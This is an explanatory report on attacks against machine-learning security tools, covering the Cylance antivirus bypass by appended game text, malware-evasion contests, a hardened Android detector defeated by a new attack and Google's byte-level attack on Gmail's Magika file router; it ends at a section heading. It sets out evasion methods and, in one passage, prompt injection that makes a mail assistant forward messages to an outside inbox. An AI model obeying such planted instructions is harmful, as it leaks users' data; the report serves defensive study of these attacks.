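# The reliability of machine-learning security tools under attack and what it means for sensitive data

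## How machine-learning security tools work and how they can be attacked

Machine-learning security tools use a trained statistical model to separate threats from harmless activity. Antivirus programs run these models on files, mail services on messages and attachments, browsers on web pages, and network monitors on connections. Newer tools screen the text that reaches AI assistants. Security differs from most other uses of machine learning, such as transcribing speech or forecasting sales, because attackers want the model to be wrong. A malware author can often obtain the same product as the victim, study how it classifies files, and rework a file until the product no longer flags it.

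Reliability and trustworthiness both matter to anyone who keeps confidential data behind such a tool. Reliability is how often the tool gives the right answer under stated conditions, including when an attacker chooses the inputs. Trustworthiness is whether there is good evidence for relying on the tool to a given degree for a given purpose. A tool can do very well in a laboratory test and still give an organisation little reason to depend on it, because the test did not include an attacker.

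### From signatures to scores

Malware, or malicious software, dates back at least to the Creeper virus of 1971, and *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of identified samples at over a billion. Antivirus firms traditionally detected malware with signatures. An analyst took apart a captured sample, picked out a byte sequence or other pattern peculiar to it, and added the pattern to a database sent to every customer. Exact patterns rarely flag harmless files, but they are weak against new variants. Firms also write looser patterns that cover whole families of malware, so the claim in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) that signature matching fails entirely on new variants is a little too strong. Looser patterns cause more false alarms, however, and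 He and colleagues say firms moved to machine learning because it was hard to balance catching variants against avoiding false alarms.

A learned detector replaces the list of patterns with a calculation. He and colleagues divide its development and use into four stages. First, developers collect a large set of files labelled malicious or benign. Second, they turn each file into a list of numbers, called features, which may represent the permissions a program requests, the text inside it, the functions it calls or its raw bytes. Static analysis extracts these numbers without running the file, while dynamic analysis runs the file and records its behaviour, which takes more resources. Third, a training algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Finally, the developers install the model on users' devices or on a server and retrain it as new malware appears.

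The model's output is a score, and an old-fashioned spam filter is the easiest place to see what that means. Many early filters used naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. Slightly simplified from the form in Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, the score of a message x with words x₁, x₂ and so on is:

score(x) = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

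The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each word then raises the score if it is more common in spam and lowers it if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks the message when the score exceeds a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Someone who is very worried about losing a real message sets it high and accepts more spam. Newer detectors compute the score in far more complicated ways, but they still compare it with a threshold.

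An attacker can use the same arithmetic to get spam past the filter. Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and a message contains two words that are each twenty times as common in spam. With natural logarithms, it scores about 6. If the threshold is 4, the filter blocks it. Adding one word that is ten times as common in legitimate mail lowers the score by 2.3, to about 3.7, and the message goes through with its sales pitch unchanged. Dalvi and colleagues treated this as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the score below the threshold and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth.

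### Where the tools stand, and how data gets out

An organisation's confidential data sits on servers, laptops and cloud accounts that staff reach through mail, browsers and office software. An intruder has to get something in through these routes, whether a program, a fake login page or a connection from a stolen account, and most security tools check what comes in. Others monitor outgoing traffic for exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of the organisation. When the tools fail, data gets out in one of three ways.

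The most obvious failure is a missed threat. If a malicious attachment scores below the detection threshold and an employee opens it, the program can copy whatever that employee can read. He and colleagues found that published attacks on malware detectors are often meant to evade detection, whichever stage they start from.

Sometimes the tool raises an alarm but nobody acts on it, because the alert is left waiting in a queue or an analyst closes it as another false alarm. The event still counts as a success in the tool's statistics, even though the intruder carries on.

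Attackers can also use these tools to steal data. Many security products and AI assistants need broad access. For example, a tool that screens or summarises mail has to read it. An attacker who gains influence over such a tool also gains some of its access, without installing malware on the victim's machine.

### Detection rate, false positives and rare threats

The detection rate, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of real threats that a tool flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a tool that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) adds that the two figures must come from the same detector, using the same decision rule on the same data. Otherwise, a lower false positive rate could come from a better model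 or from a higher threshold that lets more attacks through.

Suppose a tool examines 1,000,000 files a day, of which 100 are malicious. With a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would catch about 99 of the malicious files and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
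| All files | about 1,099 | about 998,901 | 1,000,000 |

The tool catches 99 of the 100 threats and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. This share is the tool's precision. It is low because harmless files outnumber malicious ones ten thousand to one, so even a tiny error rate on harmless files produces many false alarms. Overall accuracy hides this problem. The tool classifies 99.9% of files correctly, but a tool that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99.99%.

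Stefan Axelsson described this problem in intrusion detection in 2000 as the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisited the argument and found that most machine-learning detectors still produced about one false alarm per hundred harmless events, though rare exceptions reached one per thousand. At one per hundred, the tool above would raise some 10,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. For half of its alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

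Test collections can also conceal this. If testers ran the same tool on equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, its precision would be 99.9%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall, but warns that both can mislead when threats are overrepresented in the test set. It also recommends stating how much work the false alarms would cause.

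People disagree about where to set the alarm threshold. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) deals with commands that intruders run using software already on a computer. Its model produced far more false alarms than its developers had expected. They attributed the excess to the base rate but still advised against tuning the model to reduce false alarms, arguing that missing a real intrusion is worse and that analysts can sift the alerts. This is sound advice for an organisation with enough analysts. If each alarm in the example takes ten minutes, 1,099 alarms take 183 hours, a day's work for about 23 people. If an organisation has too few analysts, threats that a higher threshold would have missed end up among ignored alarms, and the data is no safer.

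### Average accuracy and accuracy against a chosen input

The 99% in the example is an average over the threats in some test collection, but an attacker can try many times. If an attacker sends 100 variants of a program and the tool has an independent 99% chance of catching each, the chance that it catches all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. With 69 variants, that chance is about 50%. Raising the detection rate to 99.9% lowers it to roughly 10% for 100 variants, but an attacker who sends 1,000 again has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

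Assuming that a tool's verdicts on different programs are independent can overstate or understate the risk, because near-copies of one program tend to get the same verdict. This helps the defender when the verdict is right, but once one variant passes, its near-copies will probably pass too.

An attacker who searches for the model's mistakes does better than one who sends variants blindly. Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) quotes a BBC report on an early demonstration by John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the mail filter POPFile. He sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words to each copy. Whenever a copy got through, he trained a second, "evil" filter on it, which gradually learned the best words to add. Newer methods need far fewer attempts. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference document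 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that recent attacks can defeat a classifier with typically fewer than 1,000 queries, even when the attacker sees only its answers.

A security tool's average accuracy is how often it is right on the inputs it normally receives. When measuring accuracy under attack, a threat counts as detected only if the tool flags every version of it that the attacker could produce. A tool can have 99% average accuracy and very low accuracy under attack. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes two hypothetical classifiers, one of which is more accurate when nobody is attacking but loses accuracy faster as attacks grow stronger. A buyer who compared only their accuracy without attacks would choose the wrong one. Vassilev and colleagues report that in practice, systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to hold up worse under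 attack.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Research on such attacks began in earnest with spam. Dalvi and colleagues describe how, by 2004, spammers had learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation, and filter developers were rebuilding their classifiers by hand after each new trick. Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest as a game in which the classifier anticipates the spammer's best move. They also explained why methods for concept drift, the loss of accuracy as real data moves away from the training data, do not solve the problem. Those methods allow for data that changes over time, but not for changes somebody makes in response to the classifier. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, then dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and gave efficient procedures for learning enough about a simple spam filter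 to defeat it.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013) brought the subject to image-recognition networks, then the great success of machine learning. It showed that a change to a picture too small for a person to see could make a network give a different answer, and it named such inputs adversarial examples. Biggio and others independently found a similar method that year. Many later papers date the whole field from this episode, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) took the result to suggest that, contrary to a common assumption, classifiers with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. Years of proposed defences have not removed the weakness, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates. Attention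 has shifted from tiny changes in pixels towards manipulating language models with words, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of this work.

### The terms of attack and defence

NIST AI 100-2 gives this field its common vocabulary. The current edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, was published in March 2025. It covers predictive AI, which assigns labels or scores, separately from generative AI, which produces text or images. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

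In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a deployed model so that the model misjudges it but the input keeps its real function. Researchers got malware past the Cylance antivirus model this way. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, or a store of documents it consults, so that it misjudges things later. Spammers have tried this on Gmail's filter with millions of messages. Attackers may also try to cause a flood of false positives, which He and colleagues class as an attack on a detector's availability because constant false alarms make the tool effectively useless.

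In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about them and can at most submit inputs and observe the results. Biggio and Roli point out that attackers always know something about their target. Someone attacking a malware detector knows its purpose and needs some idea of what it measures, since inserting code that never runs will not fool a detector that judges programs only by their behaviour. Attackers without access to a model's internals can use a transfer attack, in which they train a substitute model, build a white-box attack against it, and use the result on the real target. This often works because different models tend to share mistakes.

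An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Trying a defence only against older attacks is a weak test. Vassilev and colleagues cite one group that bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that circumvented 13 published defences.

Much of this research concerns images, where an attacker can adjust any pixel directly. In security, the model takes in a list of numbers (the feature space), but the attacker has to alter a real file, page or stream of traffic (the problem space). *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) lists four requirements for such an alteration. It must use changes that are actually available, preserve what the program does, survive any cleaning the defender applies first, and look plausible. Altering a file to shift one feature also tends to shift others, which the paper calls side-effect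 features. An attack that works on the numbers may therefore correspond to no working file. This is a fair reason to discount some alarming results. Of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning over six years, roughly 40 dealt with malware, and many of those considered only the feature space. Attackers do have an easy option, because software tolerates a good deal of useless padding. He and colleagues note that current query-based attacks on malware detectors add harmless-looking material and leave the malicious part alone.

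Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels, so that it learns to resist them. Vassilev and colleagues count it among the few defences that have stood up reasonably well, though it requires more computation and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Its effectiveness depends on which attacks are used in training. Berger (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, retrained detectors of Android malware on feature-space attacks and found that this helped less, or not at all, against attacks that changed real apps. Retraining on one kind of real alteration could help against other kinds. Montaruli (2025), in *Adversarial challenges and defenses in ml-driven cybersecurity systems*, also found benefits and limits when testing the method in practical settings.

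Prompt injection is an attack on generative AI. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on through the same channel, so an attacker can place text in that material that the model treats as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the model. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the text in an email, document or web page, and the user is often the victim. Unlike evasion, which makes a tool give a wrong verdict, prompt injection can make it take a wrong action. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attacker prompting a model inside an email program to forward certain messages to an outside inbox, so that the tool itself leaks the data.

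Because current defences against prompt injection do not stop every technique, Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems on the assumption that it can happen, for instance by giving separate models different permissions. This is a form of defence in depth, which uses several independent safeguards so that an attacker cannot succeed through a single failure. If two filters each miss 1% of threats, independently of each other, both miss only one in 10,000. An attacker with 100 variants then has about a 1% chance of getting one past both, compared with 63% for one filter. If the two filters miss the same files, the chance stays at 63%. Models trained on similar data tend to miss the same files, because adversarial examples that fool one often fool another. A different kind of safeguard, such as a limit on which records an employee's account can open, does not share the model's weaknesses.

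## A commercial antivirus product fooled by added text

In July 2019 Skylight Cyber, a small security firm in Sydney, showed that CylancePROTECT, a leading antivirus product, would classify known malware as harmless if someone added text from a video game to the end of the file. The product was built around a neural network, and businesses bought it to protect laptops and servers. Its maker, Cylance, belonged to BlackBerry. Spammers had similarly padded their messages with innocent words fifteen years earlier.

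Cylance promoted its machine-learning model to sell the product. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, quotes the company's claim that artificial intelligence "can truly predict attacks by weeks, months, or even years ahead" of a campaign. The claim had some basis. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes an early test with Mimikatz, a tool that intruders use to extract passwords from Windows. Changing a single byte of a program gives it a new fingerprint, which defeats the simplest signatures. Cylance still flagged the altered Mimikatz, and the researchers thought this put it ahead of more than half of its rivals.

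### Why the model trusted a game

Skylight Cyber worked out the scoring by reverse-engineering the software. The product extracts properties from a Windows program, such as its timestamp, number of sections and strings (pieces of readable text), and converts them into 7,000 numbers. A neural network reduces these to 256 numbers, transforms those into another 256, and then computes a single score. The product's logs show this score on a scale from −1000 for the most malicious files to +1000 for the most harmless. The altered Mimikatz scored −852.

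Many of the 7,000 numbers depend on strings. The engine looks up every string in the file in a large table, and each match raises or lowers some of the numbers. Strings are also the easiest property for an attacker to change, because Windows ignores extra text at the end of a program and runs the program as before. Reducing the number of sections, by contrast, takes work specific to each program. The researchers still needed strings that the network associated with harmless files.

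The researchers found the clue in a separate mechanism, which they suspected Cylance had added in a hurry to correct the network's mistakes, including false alarms. After the network scores a file, this mechanism compares the file with a few dozen known families of programs, and a close match overrides the score. One of the families was a popular online game. Making malware match the game closely enough looked hopeless, since the comparison uses thousands of features and some are very hard to alter. They reasoned instead that Cylance might also have retrained the network to classify the game correctly, and that the network might therefore treat the game's text as strong evidence of safety. When they added that text to Mimikatz, its score rose from −852 to 999.

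The added text changed the network's own score, so removing the game's files from Cylance's whitelist would not have fixed the problem. Some news reports, such as SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*, nevertheless trace the bias to that whitelisting. Skylight Cyber later reported that text from other games worked too, which also points to a general bias in the network. Skylight's account of the retraining remains an outsider's guess.

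### How often it worked

Skylight Cyber first tried the method on the ten most common malware programs of May 2019, as listed by the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit. All ten got past the product. Because ten files is a small sample, the researchers then downloaded 384 malicious files from online collections. When they added the game text several times, the product classified 340 of these files (88.54%) as harmless. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives "over 83%" for the same 384 files, and Loeb gives 84%. These are probably the same result, rounded differently, from the run in which the text was added only once.

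The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about software flaws, covered the case in vulnerability note VU#489481, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The note gives the reported success rate as "approximately 85%" of malicious files tested. It also includes Cylance's figure of 50%, the rate at which the company's internal testing produced a working bypass. That figure comes from a separate experiment, so it does not show that Skylight Cyber miscounted.

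The gap between 50% and 88% matters less than it seems to, because even at 50%, an attacker with five unrelated malicious programs has a 97% chance of getting at least one through. CERT/CC also concluded that the attack would take little effort at either rate, and noted that unsophisticated attackers could use the method on any program they had without rewriting it.

Cylance mainly objected to Skylight Cyber's description of its bypass as "universal". BlackBerry (2019) said the technique could get past one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances", and listed others, such as memory defence and script control, that it did not affect. The objection to the word is fair, since Cylance still blocked some padded files, but it is a weaker defence of the product. Skylight Cyber meant that the same method worked on nearly any program without tailoring, and it had run padded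 malware on machines protected by Cylance without any other component blocking it.

### The repair and what CERT/CC made of it

Skylight Cyber published without giving the company time to prepare a fix, and Loeb called this completely irresponsible. It did withhold the name of the game and the list of strings until September. Cylance had a repair ready by 21 July, three days after the disclosure. BlackBerry described it in three parts:

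- The software that extracts features now checks for tampering, so that manipulated features do not affect the score.
- The model can detect when certain features carry a disproportionate share of the weight.
- Cylance removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

BlackBerry added that such models are "living models" that need periodic retraining. Retraining is sensible, but the need for it fits poorly with a promise to predict attacks years ahead.

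CERT/CC thought the patch should stop the particular strings in the published attack and make similar ones harder to find, but its note concludes that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". CERT/CC inferred this from other fields, where people had already deceived neural networks of a similar structure in face recognition and in the vision systems of self-driving cars. It acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes deception harder. The day after the note appeared, *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, directed users to the note.

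Later evidence on the fix is mixed. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the testing firm SE Labs tried the researchers' techniques and some of its own against the updated product, which caught every altered file. BlackBerry had requested the test, and SE Labs used techniques that an attacker might reasonably try, but a determined adaptive attacker would study the repaired model first. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on Cylance's home edition but that it had been unable to check the business edition.

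CERT/CC advised organisations to layer their defences by having both the antivirus program on the receiving computer and a web proxy, mail server or network monitor examine each file. It advised developers to keep signatures and hand-written rules alongside their models, and to test the models with the public toolkits for generating adversarial examples.

Criminals soon began padding files themselves. By early 2020 they were adding text from news stories about President Trump's impeachment to samples of TrickBot, a program that steals personal data. Trend Micro found the same method in Emotet, which delivers TrickBot among other things. TechRadar's *Malware strains using coronavirus to avoid detection* reports that the criminals then switched to coronavirus news, and that nobody yet knew whether the text helped them. The added text shows little more than that they thought the method worth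 trying.

### Models that ignore good signs

Shortly after the disclosure, Microsoft described a type of model that padding cannot fool. Padding works on most models for the same reason as on the early spam filters: innocent features cancel suspicious ones. A monotonic model allows no cancelling. In its simplest form,

score(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0

where xᵢ is 1 if the file has feature i and 0 if it does not, and wᵢ is the weight the model has learned for that feature. Adding material to a file can only turn zeros into ones, so the score can rise but never fall. With this rule, the innocent word in the earlier spam example would add nothing, and the filter would still block the message.

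The drawback of monotonic models is that they ignore signs that a file is harmless. An ordinary program with a few unusual features looks more suspicious than it should, and raising the detection threshold to avoid flagging it lets some malware through. Microsoft accepted that its monotonic models detect less malware overall than its ordinary ones and ran the two together. It introduced its first monotonic model in late 2018, before the Cylance episode, and reported that one of these models was protecting about 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else caught.

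Later work has reduced this loss in detection. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, cite an earlier monotonic detector that lost about 13% in detection rate. Their own detector for Android apps turns every feature into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position. Extra features can never lower these maxima, and the final score never falls when a maximum rises, so adding features to an app cannot lower its score. This holds even against an attacker who knows the whole design, and none of the five families of attack they tried got a detected app through. The detector also matched the best detectors when nobody was attacking.

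The guarantee covers only additions. Herzog and colleagues do not consider attackers who remove or disguise the incriminating parts of an app, though they acknowledge this is feasible. A monotonic model also does not help with malware whose original score was too low to be flagged.

### The evasion contests

In August 2019, a few weeks after the Cylance disclosure, a public contest began in which people tried to get malware past machine-learning models. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* reports that the organisers had been planning it since well before then. Contestants received fifty malicious programs and full access to three open-source models. Each altered program had to keep working, which the organisers checked by running it in an isolated environment. *Machine learning evasion contest*, by MRG Effitas, the antivirus-testing firm that helped run it, reports that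 about 70 people registered and 11 beat at least one model. The winner, William Fleshman, scored the full 150 points, and another contestant did the same a few hours later. CrowdStrike, a security vendor, attributes Fleshman's success to text he appended to the files or inserted in them.

These were not commercial products. Elastic described the models as unfit for production, with small training sets, and two of them flagged more than half of all harmless programs as malicious. If anything, this makes the result more striking, because such models should be hard to evade. One of the two could count only evidence of malice, as Microsoft's monotonic models do, and contestants evaded it too. However, they could do more than add text. Some used packers, which compress or encrypt a program and hide its original contents, and a monotonic model does not protect against that.

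The contest also gave some support to CERT/CC's advice. MRG Effitas found that ordinary signature scanning still caught most of the files that contestants had padded at the end. But some commercial engines that use machine learning flagged the Windows calculator after someone packed it, so they were reacting to the packing rather than to what the program did.

In 2020 the organisers hid two of the three models. There were about 60 registrations, and five people beat at least one model, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020). The organisers also ran ten of the original programs through VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with dozens of antivirus engines. On average, 79% of the engines flagged the originals and 62% flagged the winner's versions. Repackaging the originals without targeting any machine-learning model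 lowered the figure to 53%. That year's prize for defenders went to a system, described in *Against All Odds* (2020), that combined several different models with a stateful defence, meaning one that takes earlier submissions into account.

In the 2021 round, the top contestants each got between 25 and 32 malicious programs past every model in the contest, though the results look at first like a turning point. Defenders had to keep false positives below 1%, and nobody achieved a perfect evasion score. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that attackers got past the best models in less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions. That rate counts every attempt, and most attempts were failed drafts of the same few programs. At 0.2%, 90,000 attempts could include up to 180 successes.

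The following year's contest turned to face recognition and phishing detection, according to Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022). A separate competition in 2025 dealt with Android malware. Its winner, described in *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025), passes each app through a sequence of networks trained in different ways, so that a change that fools one is less likely to fool the next. It kept false positives under 1% and beat the next-best entry by up to 266% when attackers could alter the features directly. If that margin refers to a score out of 100%, such as a detection rate, the runner-up scored at most about 27% where the gap was widest.

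### A hardened detector and a better attack

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, retested PAD-SMA, a defence for Android phones that had done very well in its published tests. PAD-SMA pairs a malware detector with another network that looks for signs of tampering, and its developers had put both through adversarial training. In an earlier evaluation with no limit on how much the attacker could change, fifteen kinds of attack had each succeeded less than 16.55% of the time. The new attack, σ-binary, succeeded 94.56% of the time, also with no limit.

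Jafari and Shameli-Sendi used 23,196 apps from 2011 to 2018 and represented each as 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app asks for a certain permission. The standard attacks come from image research, where values vary continuously. They repeatedly calculate which small change to each value would lower the malware score most, and then apply it. On an app this produces fractions, but an app either requests a permission or doesn't, so the attacker has to round each value to 0 or 1. Crude rounding makes the attack much less effective. When only the rounding rule changed, one well-known method's success rate against PAD-SMA rose from 8.25% with the better of the usual rules to 36.82% with a more careful one.

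The σ-binary attack builds the yes-or-no restriction into the search. It looks for the changes δ that minimise

L(x + δ) + (1/d) Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

Here x is the app's list of features, δᵢ is the change to feature i, d is the number of features and σ is a small constant. L gets smaller as both networks get closer to accepting the app. In the sum, an unchanged feature contributes 0 and a completely changed one contributes almost 1, so the sum approximates the number of altered features in a smooth form that the search can use. The attack then rounds the features one by one, starting with the largest suggested changes, and stops as soon as the app passes.

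Jafari and Shameli-Sendi gave the attacker full knowledge of both networks. The table compares PAD-SMA with an undefended network and with AT-MaxMA, a network trained on a mixture of attacks.

| Detector | False positives with no attack | Attack success, up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 3.13% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
| AT-MaxMA | 9.61% | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% |
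| PAD-SMA | 10.43% | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% |

"No limit" means that the attacker may switch as many of the 10,000 features as needed. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi worked only in the feature space and did not rebuild the apps, so their attacker has more freedom than a real malware author. The 94.56% figure therefore describes an attacker with full knowledge and no engineering constraints. It does not measure the share of Android malware that could get past such a detector on a phone.

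The result still matters even though the attack was allowed unlimited changes. Half of the successful attacks on PAD-SMA changed 13 features or fewer, and with only 50 changes allowed the success rate was already close to 90%. The earlier figure of 16.55% also came from tests that allowed unlimited changes, so that freedom cannot explain the difference. Much of the difference comes from the effort put into the attacks. When Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tuned two older attacks to this defence and rounded them properly, both succeeded about 80% of the time. A published robustness figure measures a defence only against the attacks that were tried, at the strength at which they were tried, and a better attack can only make the figure worse.

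Secrecy did help PAD-SMA, as only 3.32% of attacks succeeded when the attacker did not know about the tamper-detecting network. But that kind of secret is hard to keep in a product that anyone can install, as Cylance discovered. The false positive rate of 10.43% is a more immediate obstacle, because it would mean about 104,000 false alarms a day in the earlier example of a million files a day.

The same caution applies to a newer defence that looks even stronger. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) used an attack tool against a detector of Windows malware, retrained the detector on the samples that evaded it, and repeated the cycle. Evasion rates that had been as high as 90% fell to between 0 and 1.89%. However, the final test used the same tool that had supplied the training examples, so the defence has yet to be tested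 against a different attack method. The experiment also covered only one type of model and three malware families.

### Commercial products in 2026

There is less evidence on the products that organisations buy. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) describes a growing gap between academic research and industrial practice. Academic tests usually attack a single model, whereas a commercial service tends to chain several components. Gmail, for example, uses one model to identify an attachment's file type before others examine its contents.

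The large vendors seem to have become hard to beat with publicly available tools. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports a test of malware altered by several automatic generators on VirusTotal, which ran 70 engines at the time. Most of the ten leading products resisted well, while some of the others let many of the altered files through. This agrees with a 2023 result cited by Jurečková and colleagues, in which the best combination of tools evaded leading antivirus products 15.9% of the time. But *Mutate to Bypass* (2026) reports higher evasion rates against seven commercial endpoint products. In 90 runs per product, the rates ranged from 20.0% to 87.8% at first and from 18.9% to 83.3% a month later.

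The defence against padding has improved since 2019, because a monotonic model rules the trick out by construction. Against attackers who rework the program itself, results vary too much by product and attack to claim a general improvement yet. Some apparent progress may also be accidental. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of Windows malware detectors, points out that a few models may score well under attack only because they read a limited stretch of each file and the added material falls outside it. Such models also never examine anything else outside that stretch.

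## Malware past Gmail's attachment scanner

Gmail identifies the file type of each attachment with a small neural network called Magika, which reads at most 1,536 bytes of each file. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind showed that changing a few of those bytes could send a malicious PDF to the wrong scanner and on to an inbox. They found that a determined attacker could defeat each of the five existing defences they tried, then designed one that Google now runs in Gmail. The team had Gmail's permission and sent malware only to its own accounts.

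### How Gmail sorts attachments

By 2020 Gmail was scanning more than 300 billion attachments a week, and malicious documents made up 58% of the malware aimed at its users, according to Google's *Improving Malicious Document Detection in Gmail with Deep Learning* (2020). Of the malicious documents Gmail blocked, 63% differed from one day to the next, so a list of known files goes out of date quickly. The scanner that Google added for Office documents in late 2019 therefore extracts any macros (small programs embedded in a document), undoes attempts to disguise them, and passes what it finds to a neural network.

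Running every such scanner on every file would take too much computation, so Gmail checks attachments in three stages. A fast signature check looks for obvious signs of malware. A router then identifies the file's type, such as PDF or JavaScript, and picks a specialist scanner for that type. Finally, that scanner looks for malicious content.

The router has to identify a file's type from its contents, because the extension can be missing or false. Older tools do this with hand-written rules, which work well for formats with a fixed opening and badly for text formats. The standard Unix tool can mistake JavaScript for plain text because of spaces around an equals sign. For *Magika*, Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) instead trained a neural network on 24 million files of 113 types. It averaged 99% on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, while the best older tool averaged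 88% even when scored only on the types it recognised.

Magika reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file and computes a probability for each file type. It chooses the most likely type that clears a threshold set for that type, and otherwise labels the file as plain text or unknown. It takes about six milliseconds per file regardless of file size, because it always reads the same amount.

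Magika made Gmail better at catching ordinary malware. Google's *Magika* (2024), the post announcing its public release, reports that 11% more files reached the specialist document scanners than under the previous hand-written rules. Fratantonio and colleagues estimated that Magika sent several million files a day to the Office scanners that would otherwise have gone unscanned.

### Why the router is the easier target

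A good PDF scanner unpacks a file and examines the scripts inside, so an attacker has to disguise what the file does to get past it. The router, which chooses a scanner for each attachment, only identifies the file type, using 1,536 bytes that may have nothing to do with the malicious part. If it misclassifies a PDF as a Windows program, it sends the file to a scanner that checks for features no PDF has, and the attacker doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner.

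Google published Magika's code and weights (the numbers the network learned in training) in February 2024, and Gmail ran the same weights. Nasr and colleagues suspected this and checked by sending several files through Gmail, which behaved like the public version. An attacker could therefore mount a white-box attack from the start by downloading the model Gmail used, testing changes offline as often as necessary, and calculating which ones would work.

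Magika's developers had warned that attackers might exploit the open model with small changes to a file, though they thought automating such changes while keeping the file usable "may be non-trivial". Gmail adopted Magika anyway, alongside its older type-identification tools, because it was more accurate on many important file types.

### From five bytes to thirteen

The researchers tested 1,130 files, ten from each of Magika's 113 types, which Magika's developers supplied from their own test set. That set came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and VirusTotal, and excluded any VirusTotal file that an antivirus engine had flagged. The test files were therefore mostly ordinary files standing in for malware. This is reasonable, since the router judges only a file's type, but it means that the success rates measure how often Magika mistook the type, not how often malware got through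 Gmail.

For a file x, the attack looks for the smallest set of changes δ that makes the model M name a different type:

minimise ‖δ‖₀ subject to M(x + δ) ≠ M(x)

Here ‖δ‖₀ is the number of bytes changed. The researchers adapted a search method that two of them, Nasr and Carlini, had helped develop for finding text that manipulates language models. At each step, the method uses the model's gradient, which indicates how changing each byte would affect the model's error, to pick the most influential positions. It then tries new values there, keeps the one that works best, and repeats.

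The first experiment did not require the altered files to still open. Changing five bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of them, and fewer than three bytes were enough for more than half. Five bytes is 0.3% of what Magika reads, a proportion that Nasr and colleagues note is in line with attacks on other models. The number of bytes is small mostly because Magika reads so little of each file.

The second experiment kept the files usable by changing only "blind spots", bytes that a program ignores when it opens the file, such as comments and descriptive fields. Most common formats have room for more than 1,000 such bytes near the beginning of the file. The researchers tested about 70 files, ten each of PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG images, Linux programs and JavaScript. They fooled Magika 90% of the time with 13 bytes changed, and every time with no limit on changes. Office files needed the most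 changes. The researchers did not check in every format that malware would still work after the changes.

### A malicious PDF in the inbox

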